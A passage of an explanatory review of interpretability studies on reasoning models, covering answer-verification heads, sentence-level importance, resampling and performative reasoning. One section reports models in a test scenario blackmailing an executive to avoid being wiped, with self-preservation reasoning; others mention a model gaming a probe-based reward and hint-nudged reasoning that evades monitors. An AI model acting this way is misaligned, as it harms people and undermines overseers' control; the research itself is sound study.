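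where the sum runs over N of the neurons that promote words for success. It is high when what the head writes tends to push both inputs of a neuron up together. In a two-number example, if **g**M is (2, −1) and **w**M is (1, 1), the neuron contributes 1.76 − 0.27, or about 1.5. If **g**M is (−1, −1) instead, it contributes about −0.5. The score adapts an older measure of how strongly components in different layers communicate. It ignores interactions between heads and everything that the layers in between do to the signal, so it can rank candidate heads but can't prove that they matter. For that, the team had to switch them off.

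### Switching off neurons and heads

The researchers tested the model on 300 problems for which it had found a correct solution and recognized it as correct. Each time it was about to write a verdict, they disabled some of its components and counted how often it then failed to recognize a correct result.

Disabling the "success" neurons in layers 18 to 36, 50 per layer, weakened the model's confidence but left its verdict in place. On average the probability of "this" fell, but it was still the most likely next word. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the fall. The text says from 0.98 to 0.70, while a chart's caption says from 0.98 to 0.54. The full layer-by-layer chart in the appendix resolves the conflict: 0.54 is the value at layer 35 and 0.70 the value at layer 36, the final layer, so the text is right and the shorter chart is off by one layer. (The appendix caption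 gives yet another figure, 0.51, which is left over from the earlier version.)

Disabling the "failure" neurons as well made the intervention more effective. These neurons are inactive when the model has found a solution, but under SiLU an inactive neuron often has a slightly negative activation, so it adds its output vector in reverse. Many of these reversed vectors promote words with the opposite meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 27 promotes "failed" and "inefficient", and its reversed vector promotes "successfully". An inactive "failure" neuron can therefore add a little to the evidence for success. The reversed words aren't always exact opposites, since a neuron that promotes "impossible" promotes "might" and "maybe" when reversed.

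Disabling the heads had a much larger effect. With all 33 off, the model almost always failed to recognize its correct solutions. Lee and colleagues then switched heads off one at a time in order of their scores, and found that disabling heads 10, 11 and 14 of layer 17 was enough. As a control, they disabled random sets of 33 and of 3 heads, but the paper shows those rates only as bars in a chart. Given the numbers 11, 5 and 68 and a target of 62, the model computed 68 − 11 + 5 = 62, wrote "not 62 − 11 + 5", and kept searching. Sometimes it marked a correct result as wrong but still gave it as the answer, which the team counted as a partial success for the intervention.

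Turning off the three heads reduced the activations of most of the "success" neurons to around zero or below, so the heads drive those neurons. But the neurons can't be the only route from the heads to the verdict, because disabling them didn't change it. The rest of the signal may travel through neurons outside the selected 50 per layer, or directly from the heads to the final layer.

When the heads are turned off, the model's predictions for the next word closely resemble those it makes after a wrong attempt. The simplest explanation is that the model predicts "not" by default, unless the heads signal that the number just written matches the target. That default would suit a game in which most attempts fail. The test set contained only problems the model had solved, so it can't show whether the heads also keep the model from accepting wrong results.

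Ranking the heads in other ways gave six other sets, of 6 to 17 heads each, that also stop the check when disabled. The sets overlap heavily, with head 14 of layer 17 in all six and all three of the original heads in four. Ranking heads by how much attention they pay to the target gave a set of eight without head 11, so head 11 can't do the check without at least some of those eight. The paper therefore claims only to have found "a necessary component of a potentially larger verification circuit". It does not report disabling the other 30 heads to test whether the original three are enough to do the check.

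The number of heads found also depends on how many neurons they are scored against. Scoring against 200 neurons gave the set of three, while 50 neurons gave 15 heads and 300 gave 12. In an earlier working note, *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* (2025), Lee had stopped the check in the 11, 5 and 68 example by switching off 29 heads chosen by looking at their attention patterns, and these included all three of the later heads.

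### Pushing the verdict

The probe's directions can also change the model's verdict on its answer. The team added the "this" direction to layers 24 through 36 at every third attempt. On the problem with 3, 87 and 38, the model wrote "52! Yes, we got it!" and submitted an equation that equals 52 when the target was 46. On another problem, it wrote "Indeed" after a wrong result, but wrote "No luck" a line later and kept searching. Adding the direction at every attempt made it repeat "Yes! It works!". The paper presents these only as examples and doesn't measure how often the steering works. In the first note, Lee concedes that the vector probably just makes synonyms of "correct" more likely, and that adding the word "exactly!" to the trace would probably do the same.

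*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, tested a correctness probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was trained to imitate worked traces of the arithmetic game Countdown and then given a short run of reinforcement learning. At the end of the model's reasoning, the probe predicted whether its answer would be right with a score of 0.912 before reinforcement learning and 0.982 after it (0.5 is chance). But pushing the model along the probe's direction changed its accuracy no more than a random push did, with differences between −7 and +2 percentage points over 97 traces.

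The two results are compatible. Lee's team intervened on 13 layers and changed the word the model writes as its verdict, while Yeung and Ramaswamy intervened on one layer and measured whether the final answer was correct. A model can be made to write "this works" after a wrong sum without getting any better at sums. Choosing the answer that Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe rated highest among 16 attempts still raised accuracy by 12 points. But when they used the probe's score as the reward for further training, accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points, because the model learned to write in a style that the probe rated highly. The same problem could arise in other attempts to train models against their own internal checks.

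### The base model and a distilled R1 model

To test whether reinforcement learning built this check from nothing, Lee and colleagues examined the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, before any Countdown training. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model distilled from R1. Neither model writes Countdown traces in the uniform format unprompted, so the team put five worked examples from the trained model into the prompt. Both models could then play the game in that format.

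| Model | Training for reasoning | Target-reading heads | Smaller set | Effect of switching heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown model, 3B | zero-RL | 33 of 576 | 3 | check fails almost always with either set |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | none | 33 of 576 | same 3 | check fails almost always with 33, counting partial successes; less often with 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | imitation | 552 of 1,920 | 351 | mostly partial: the model rejects a correct result, then corrects itself |

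Even without any training on the game, the base model compares results with the target through the same kind of heads. Because the three heads mattered less there, Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads. The evidence that the mechanism already existed and was strengthened is good. It is less certain that training concentrated it, because the team chose the three heads for their effect in the trained model, and heads chosen that way would probably matter less in any other model. Searching the base model for its own smallest set of heads would show whether its check is really more spread out. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) argues for a larger role for training, reporting that new specialized attention heads emerge in reasoning models during post-training. Both could be true, since matching two numbers is a simple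 operation that is useful for many pretraining tasks.

The worked examples also limit what the experiment shows. They show the base model five times that a matching number gets "this works" and any other number gets "not". The experiment shows that the base model can carry out the check once it has seen the pattern, but not that it would check its work unprompted, which is the part of self-verification that reinforcement learning is supposed to have added.

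The evidence from the 14-billion-parameter model is weaker. To find its neurons, the team translated the probe from the 3-billion-parameter model using a linear map between the two models' vocabularies, and found neurons for words like "successfully" and "cannot reach". To find its heads, they lowered the attention threshold from 10% to 5%, because the worked examples make the prompt longer and spread attention more thinly. At 10%, disabling the heads stopped the check completely only 0.4% of the time and partially 25% of the time. At 2.5%, the model often stopped following the format altogether. At 5%, 552 heads qualify, more than a quarter of the total, so disabling them all is an imprecise intervention. Disabling a smaller set of 351 worked better, so including some of the extra heads seems to make the intervention less effective.

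After rejecting a correct result, the distilled model typically wrote something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take this as a hint of a larger verification circuit. But their procedure switches the heads off only when a verdict is about to appear, so the heads are working again by the time the model writes "Wait". A simpler possibility is that the same heads might produce the correction when the model rechecks its answer, since its imitation training included many examples of rechecking. Keeping the heads off for the rest of the trace would distinguish the two explanations.

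### Checking without a target

In Countdown, the question gives the target number that the model checks its answer against. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification, in contrast to prior-based verification, which relies on general knowledge. They speculate that both use similar directions, but have no evidence for this. In a March 2025 note, Lee had already called the mechanism "perhaps expected" in hindsight and said the biggest open question was problems whose answer isn't in the context.

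Sometimes a model can make its own target. If it solves a problem by two different methods, the earlier result is in the trace, and heads that match numbers could compare the two. It can also put a candidate answer back into the conditions of the problem, as sentence 8 of the invented trace did with n = 18. In both cases the comparison is easy, and the hard part is producing something independent to compare with. Two calculations that share a mistake will agree with each other, so a correct comparison can still mislead, as it did when the miscalculated 113 was compared with 46.

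Many steps, such as a claim that one line of a proof follows from the last, offer nothing to match. Checking them requires some internal estimate that a step is wrong. *Finding an Error Detection Feature in DeepSeek R1* describes a direction in the model's activations that becomes active at the mistaken token, often even when the trace never mentions the mistake. Changing the activations along this direction made models correct themselves when nothing was wrong, or ignore real mistakes. Some pretrained models also have attention heads that detect arithmetic errors. *The Termination Circuit* traces Qwen3-1.7B's decision to stop thinking on grade-school problems to a small group of late feed-forward layers, which it interprets as a gate that opens once the answer has passed a check. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, a study of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on a puzzle adapted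 from the Tower of Hanoi, also identifies self-verification as important to the outcome of their attempts. None of this work traces a path from attention heads to verdict as completely as the work on Countdown does.

An estimate of this kind will be wrong more often than a match between two numbers, so it matters how many errors a check can make and still help. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied this in small transformers that don't use natural language, and proved that reflection is guaranteed to improve results if the errors of the check stay within certain bounds. A simplified case shows why a bound is needed. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, the check accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and the model tries again until the check accepts something. If the attempts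 are independent, the final accuracy is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

With p = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, accuracy rises from 30% to about 66%. When the target is in the prompt, b can be close to zero, and accuracy approaches 100% as long as the model computes its sums correctly. If the check accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, a and b are equal, and accuracy stays at 30% however many times the model tries again.

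## Which sentences of a reasoning trace change the answer

Lee and colleagues knew where in each Countdown line to intervene, but an ordinary trace can run to more than a hundred sentences, any of which might have settled the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each sentence changes the final answer. They report that a few sentences, which they call thought anchors, have outsized influence, and that these are typically planning or backtracking sentences.

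### Forcing an answer early

Earlier studies often measured a sentence's importance by cutting the trace off after it and adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They then compared the result with that of cutting the trace off one sentence earlier.

The invented trace about multiples of 7 shows the problem. In sentence 5, the model stops counting from one solution and decides to go through all seven remainders. If interrupted there, it would probably still answer three or four, because it has not calculated the remainders. If interrupted after sentence 6, which contains the calculation, it could answer six. The method would attribute the change in the answer to sentence 6 and almost none of it to sentence 5, although sentence 5 made the calculation very likely.

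Bogdan and colleagues instead had the model finish the trace 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, with different random choices each time. Comparing the two sets of final answers shows the sentence's full effect, including the effect of the calculations that follow from it.

They used the distilled Qwen-14B, which was trained by imitation alone. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition math problems from the MATH dataset and picked ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. If a model almost always gets a problem right, no single sentence can change the outcome much. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They stopped analyzing each trace at the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

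GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories based on those of Venhoff and colleagues: problem setup, planning, fact retrieval, computation, uncertainty management, result consolidation, self-checking and stating the final answer. Computation makes up 32.7% of the sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, planning 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%. Uncertainty management includes backtracking and any expression of confusion, even "Hmm, let's see."

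### Counterfactual importance

The team's main measure is counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

A is the final answer when the trace contains sentence S, and A′ is the final answer when the model writes another sentence T in its place. The condition T ≉ S keeps only replacements that differ from S in meaning.

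Suppose the model only ever reaches two answers to a problem. When the sentence is kept, 80 of 100 continuations reach answer A, and when a different sentence replaces it, 50 of 100 do. The importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19, because KL divergence depends on their order. Even if the sentence had no effect and the answers split evenly, chance alone would make two sets of 100 continuations differ by about 0.01 nats on average.

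The condition on meaning matters because a model that starts again from just before a sentence often writes the same thing in other words. Suppose 60 of the 100 replacements are paraphrases, and 48 of their continuations reach A, the same 80% as before. The other 40 replacements differ in meaning, and 20 of their continuations reach A. If all 100 are counted, 68 reach A and the importance falls from 0.22 to 0.04, so the sentence looks unimportant only because the model usually writes it or a paraphrase. To compare meanings, the team used an embedding model, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. They counted two sentences as different if their cosine similarity was below 0.8, the median for an original sentence and its replacement.

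One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits and arrives at 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three. The share of continuations that end correctly falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value", and the model decides to convert the number to decimal. The share then rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the number needs 19 bits. The team published five replacements for sentence 13. The two in which the model set out to convert the whole number led to the right answer, and the other three did not. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't converted anything yet.

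GPT-4o labeled sentence 13 as planning, although the reasoning model is also backtracking there. The categories therefore can't cleanly separate the influence of planning from that of backtracking.

### Links between sentences

Resampling can also show how one sentence affects a later sentence F:

$$\text{importance}(S_i \to F) = P(F \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(F \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

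F counts as appearing if the continuation contains a sentence whose cosine similarity to F is above 0.8. A positive result means writing S makes F more likely.

Another problem asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. In the incorrect trace, the model calculates a difference of 89 and then writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence raises the probability of each of five later sentences of doubt or checking by 0.25 to 0.32, but the trace still ends with a wrong answer. The correct difference is 90, and the model got 89 because it counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.

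Bogdan and colleagues also looked for such links inside the network, assuming that later text draws heavily on important sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences and calculated how much each sentence receives from later ones, ignoring its nearest neighbors. Some heads concentrate on a few sentences, which the team measured with kurtosis. Kurtosis is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. They called the most concentrated heads receiver heads. Heads that scored high on half of the problems tended to score high on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67.

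The evidence that reasoning training produced these heads is mixed. In the distilled Qwen-14B, the most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through receiver heads as in the corresponding base model, but the distilled Llama-8B showed no difference from its base model. The heads seem to matter modestly for accuracy. Disabling 512 of the distilled Qwen-14B's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when they were receiver heads, and to 37% when they were mostly other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49% and 53% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

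Attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the model uses it, so the team also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later token changed. In the base-16 trace, this method linked the early doubt about 20 bits to the later statement that the answer is 19 and to the explanation about leading zeros. Like strong steering, blocking attention can disturb the model in unnatural ways, so the team compared the results with those from resampling. The two measures agreed in direction in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

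Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deleted each sentence instead and measured how much less probable the later text became. Across four models and five datasets, their scores almost always predicted the effect of deleting several sentences better than the attention-blocking method did. But their test measures the same quantity their scores are based on, which gives their method an advantage.

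The measures agree about some categories and not others:

| Category | Counterfactual importance | Attention from receiver heads |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | high | high |
| Uncertainty management, including backtracking | high | high |
| Self-checking | low | high |
| Computation | low | low |

Computation sentences score highest when the model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, because the calculation produces the number in the answer. They score low under resampling because the model nearly always does the calculation once it has a plan. A calculation can therefore be essential to the answer and still have little counterfactual importance.

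Self-checking sentences receive a lot of attention, but replacing them hardly changes the answer. They tend to come in the second half of a trace, when the answer may be nearly settled. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, also found written checks with almost no effect on the answer. A sentence's position also affects its receiver-head score. Late sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention, but they are closer on average to the sentences that follow them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidates their results, though their only correction for it was to ignore close neighbors.

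### When a removed step comes back

Replacing a sentence at one position doesn't keep its content out of the rest of the trace. If a model writes "Let me think" instead of "Let me convert it to decimal," it may still think of the conversion two sentences later. The replaced sentence would then appear to have no effect, even though its idea decides the answer. Many of the same researchers tried to solve this problem in a follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025).

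They resample from the sentence's position and search the new continuation for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If that sentence is similar enough, they resample again from there, and they repeat this until the content no longer returns. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then measure importance using only the continuations from which the content is completely absent:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

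The team applied this to a blackmail scenario from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment. In the scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant reads that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. The team tested four reasoning models, including an updated DeepSeek-R1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, both from families whose developers used imitation and reinforcement learning in training. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

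Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," were the least resilient. Their content disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing it changed the distribution of outcomes by 0.001 to 0.003 nats, about as much as changing the probability of one of two outcomes from 50% to 53%. Planning sentences, in which the model settles on a threat, had more influence. The original counterfactual measure had rated all the categories about equally.

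Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are mostly after-the-fact justification. Their conclusion is reasonable for the sentences, but it is weaker evidence about the motive. The prompt tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so a concern with survival could come from the prompt and affect the model's choices whether or not the model writes it down. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't look inside the model and don't rule this out.

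### Edited text and resampled text

Many experiments on reasoning traces insert a sentence that the researchers wrote. Macar and colleagues compared this method with sampling the sentence from the model itself. At selected points in the blackmail traces, they inserted sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models' traces or from the same model in a different context. They also sampled many next sentences from the model at each of these points and kept those with the intended meaning.

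The inserted sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate on average, while the resampled ones changed it much more and in some cases eliminated blackmail. In one trace, the model had noted that only Kyle could start the wipe. The researchers added "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and the model kept discussing Kyle's keycard without addressing the doubt.

The researchers think foreign text has weaker effects because it doesn't fit what comes before it, so the model ignores or overrides it. Part of the difference may be that a model's own sentences are more specific. For example, "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it, while "I'm not sure" could appear anywhere. The improbability of the inserted text can't fully explain the difference, because sentences built by an AI agent that could see the model's word probabilities also had weaker effects.

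Mathematics is a partial exception. In mathematics problems, handwritten insertions had no immediate effect on the reasoning in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled sentences. In the blackmail scenario, the figures were 25% and 11%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Hand-edited traces may therefore be less misleading for mathematics problems, which most studies of backtracking use, than for decisions like the one about Kyle.

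### Hints that the model never mentions

A model's answer can also depend on something its trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave the distilled Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)," where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of B answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

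They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model continue 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Across all the traces, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. The team calls this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices, including whether to backtrack.

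Someone monitoring such a trace might therefore find no false statement to flag. The gradual rise in the probability of B is weaker evidence, because any trace that ends in B should make B more likely as it goes on. Comparing these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the rise is due to the hint.

### Limits of resampling

The method takes a lot of compute. Generating 100 continuations for every sentence of 20 traces means about 288,000 continuations, or some 600 million tokens for ten problems if each continuation is half as long as a full trace. Macar and colleagues see it as a tool for offline analysis rather than live monitoring. They also tried a version that needs less compute on résumé screening with Qwen3-8B, generating only one continuation per sentence but averaging over hundreds of traces and clusters of similar sentences. This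 estimates the typical effect of a kind of sentence, but not the effect of one sentence in one trace.

Both studies use an embedding model to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Such a model would probably rate "there are 48 fours" and "there are 49 fours" as nearly identical, although that difference decides the answer to the page-number problem. The filter could therefore discard the replacements that would show that a calculation matters. It also leaves few replacements when the context strongly determines the next sentence, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate is unreliable with fewer than ten. In the two-answer example, ten replacements would produce an average shift of about 0.06 nats by chance.

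The ranking of categories comes from only ten problems. The team repeated the resampling with the distilled Llama-8B and got a similar ranking, but they used the same problems, and both models learned to reason from R1's traces. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek et al., 2026) looked, in five reasoning models, for the smallest set of steps that still leads the model to the right answer, but its attempt to classify those steps by function was inconclusive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) found that for Qwen3-1.7B in its thinking mode, uncertainty management and computation were the categories most likely to matter in correct traces. This gives some independent support to the high rank of uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, but not to the low rank of computation.

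Instead of KL divergence, Du and colleagues also measure importance by advantage, the change in the probability of reaching the trace's own final answer when a step is added. KL divergence measures how much the answers changed but not in which direction, and it counts shifts between two irrelevant wrong answers. In the invented example with paraphrases included, adding the sentence raises the probability of A from 0.68 to 0.80, so its advantage is +0.12.

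They estimated this from 50 continuations per step and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. With thinking turned off, only 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps met this standard, and fewer did with it on. Hard problems almost always had at least one consequential step, but easy ones often had none. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved about half the time, so single sentences probably matter more in their traces than usual.

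### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du and colleagues describe a trace on a geometry problem in which two similar-looking steps have different effects. In the first, the model raises a possible error in the problem setup and decides to check again, which has no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it raises a possible error in the coordinates of point A and finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

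To test this more widely, researchers asked language models to rate every step of a trace, then compared the ratings with the measured advantages. Guessing scores about 0.02 on this comparison, and even a perfect rater could reach only about 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best rater without special training scored about one-ninth of that maximum. After training on thousands of measured steps, raters reached 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended correctly. Wrong traces may be easier to rate partly because the model that wrote them often commits to the wrong answer in the last step, which is easy to spot.

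The readers were language models, not people. The main results come from a small model with thinking turned off, though the team reports the same pattern with thinking on. Still, the result casts doubt on any study that judges which steps matter by reading them, including studies that treat "wait" as a sign of an important turn in the reasoning.

The reasoning model's activations may contain information about which steps matter that is hard to get from the text. Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether individual steps could be removed without losing the right answer, and it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that read the reasoning model's activations during the same steps were right at least 80% of the time, even though the model had not yet written anything that used the step. The labels came from a method that uses the reasoning model's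 gradients, which might favor the probes, so the team repeated the test with other labels as a control.

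## Whether written rechecking reflects a change of mind

A probe can also predict a model's final answer while the model is still writing, so researchers can test whether it has already settled on an answer when it writes "wait, let me check". In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a trace performative when the model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They studied the updated 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

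Both models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, has 5,280 usable questions in 57 subjects, and most of them mainly test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to solve.

### Three ways to tell when the answer is settled

The simplest method is to force an early answer. Boppana and colleagues ended the thinking section partway through and read the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as its next token.

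Their second method is an attention probe, which takes a weighted average of the activations over all the tokens so far, with weights learned in training, and turns the result into a probability for each option. The team trained it on traces cut at random points, with the model's own final answer as the label whether or not that answer was correct. On R1's MMLU traces it predicted the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. An ordinary probe that reads one token at a time did so 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% of an attention probe trained on random labels. The information seems to be concentrated at particular tokens, so a probe that reads only the latest one usually misses it.

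The third method used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the text so far and predict which option the reasoning model would choose. Gemini was instructed not to solve the question itself and to return "N/A" if the text showed no leaning. It has access only to the text, while the other two methods use the reasoning model's internal state. If those two methods predict the answer much earlier than Gemini does, the reasoning model holds information that it has not yet written down.

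### Easy questions and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first step of R1's reasoning, but the reader matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply each method's accuracy rises over the trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises by 0.15, from 0.80 to 0.95, and the reader's rises by 0.55, from 0.40 to 0.95. The gap is then 0.40. If both rise from 0.30 to 0.90, the gap is zero, and the reader learns about as much from each new stretch of text as that stretch adds to the model's own state.

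| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is sharp for R1 and much weaker for gpt-oss, whose gap only halves on the hard questions. Part of every gap comes from the reader's instructions, which made it slow to commit to an answer, but the instructions were the same for both question sets, so they can't explain the difference between the sets. The probe results on GPQA are weaker evidence. The team trained the probe only on MMLU, and on GPQA it was right 68% of the time for R1 and 51% for gpt-oss. Forced answering needs no training, though, and it shows the same pattern for R1.

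Whether a question is easy depends on the model. In the distilled Qwen-1.5B, the probe started near chance on the same MMLU questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The probe could predict the larger distilled models' answers earlier, and the full R1's earliest.

The probe's confidence matched its accuracy well, so the team also used it to stop R1 early. In their abstract, they report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy. In the body of the paper, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA, and each kept 97% of the original accuracy. They don't explain the mismatch. By either set of figures, a good part of the text adds little, even on questions where the reasoning is mostly real.

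### Backtracking and internal confidence

Gemini also marked the steps at which R1 backtracked, expressed a sudden realization or reconsidered something. Boppana and colleagues call these steps inflection points. They then selected the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level.

| Inflection points per step, R1 on MMLU | High-confidence traces | All other traces |
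|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

For gpt-oss the totals were 0.053 and 0.096. In the abstract, the team writes that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, and takes this as a sign that they track genuine uncertainty. The table supports a milder claim, that the rate roughly doubles when the model is less sure. If traces in the two groups were equally long, about a quarter of R1's inflection points would still fall in the high-confidence group. The comparison group would also include a trace that climbs steadily from 85% to 99%, which involves no real change of mind.

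The labels are somewhat noisy. The instructions given to Gemini listed "Wait," and "Hmm" as cues, so it could have mistaken a habitual "wait" for a change of course. In Kou and colleagues' study, revisions became rarer over training according to one of the two language-model judges, but more common according to human experts.

Any link between whole responses and inflection points becomes unreliable from one step to the next. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's probability for its leading answer and checked the ten steps that followed. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after such a jump as in stretches without one. On GPQA it was not, and a written inflection rarely predicted a later jump on either dataset. For gpt-oss, the inflections seemed to come before the jumps, and changing the window or the threshold altered the results substantially.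 They conclude that no simple local pattern holds.

Two of their R1 traces show the extremes, one with no change of mind in the probe and one with a clear change. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe stayed above 90% for one answer throughout. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first one that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model noticed the difference between versions, and its written answer and the probe's top answer changed together.

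### How often a recheck changes the answer

Boppana and colleagues measured what the model seems to believe, whereas *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what it writes. The study collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, four trained with reinforcement learning and four distilled, on five mathematics datasets. It used gpt-oss-120b to find every line that proposes an answer, and human raters accepted 94% of 426 such lines. It counts the text between one proposed answer and the next as a reflection.

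In the invented trace about multiples of 7, the model proposes three in sentence 2 and six in sentence 7, so sentences 3 through 6 are one corrective reflection. If the model then repeated "six" after the check in sentence 8, that check would be confirmatory.

Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first proposed answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The pattern was the same for both kinds of training. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5 judging that about 85% to 95% of the model's rechecks only confirmed earlier results.

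The 2% figure makes rechecking look weaker than it is, because it includes reflections that start from a right answer and so have nothing to correct. If 80 of 100 reflections start from a right answer, two corrections are 10% of the remaining 20. Kang and colleagues report that in some small models they fine-tuned on Qwen3-8B's traces, the next proposed answer after a wrong one was right about 4% to 6% of the time.

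Cutting out the rechecks altogether by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first proposed answer reduced token use by 30%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The model made a quarter more mistakes. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

Models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, which fits the performative traces on MMLU. On the easier datasets, they reached a first answer early and then confirmed it repeatedly, while on the AIME they spent most of the trace reaching a first answer.

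To find out what training improves, Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning that followed imitation training. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion one, while the gain from later reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3. In imitation training, small models that learned from traces with six proposed answers were about 4 points more accurate than those that learned from the same number of tokens in traces with one, and nearly all of the gain was again in the first answer. Raising the share of corrective reflections in the training traces from none to all made no consistent difference.

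All of this leaves out the reasoning before the first answer, where a model may drop an approach or repair a step without having proposed a result. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) covers some of this earlier reasoning and reports that when a check on an intermediate step led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Kang and colleagues' count would not include those corrections.

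### True and decorative steps

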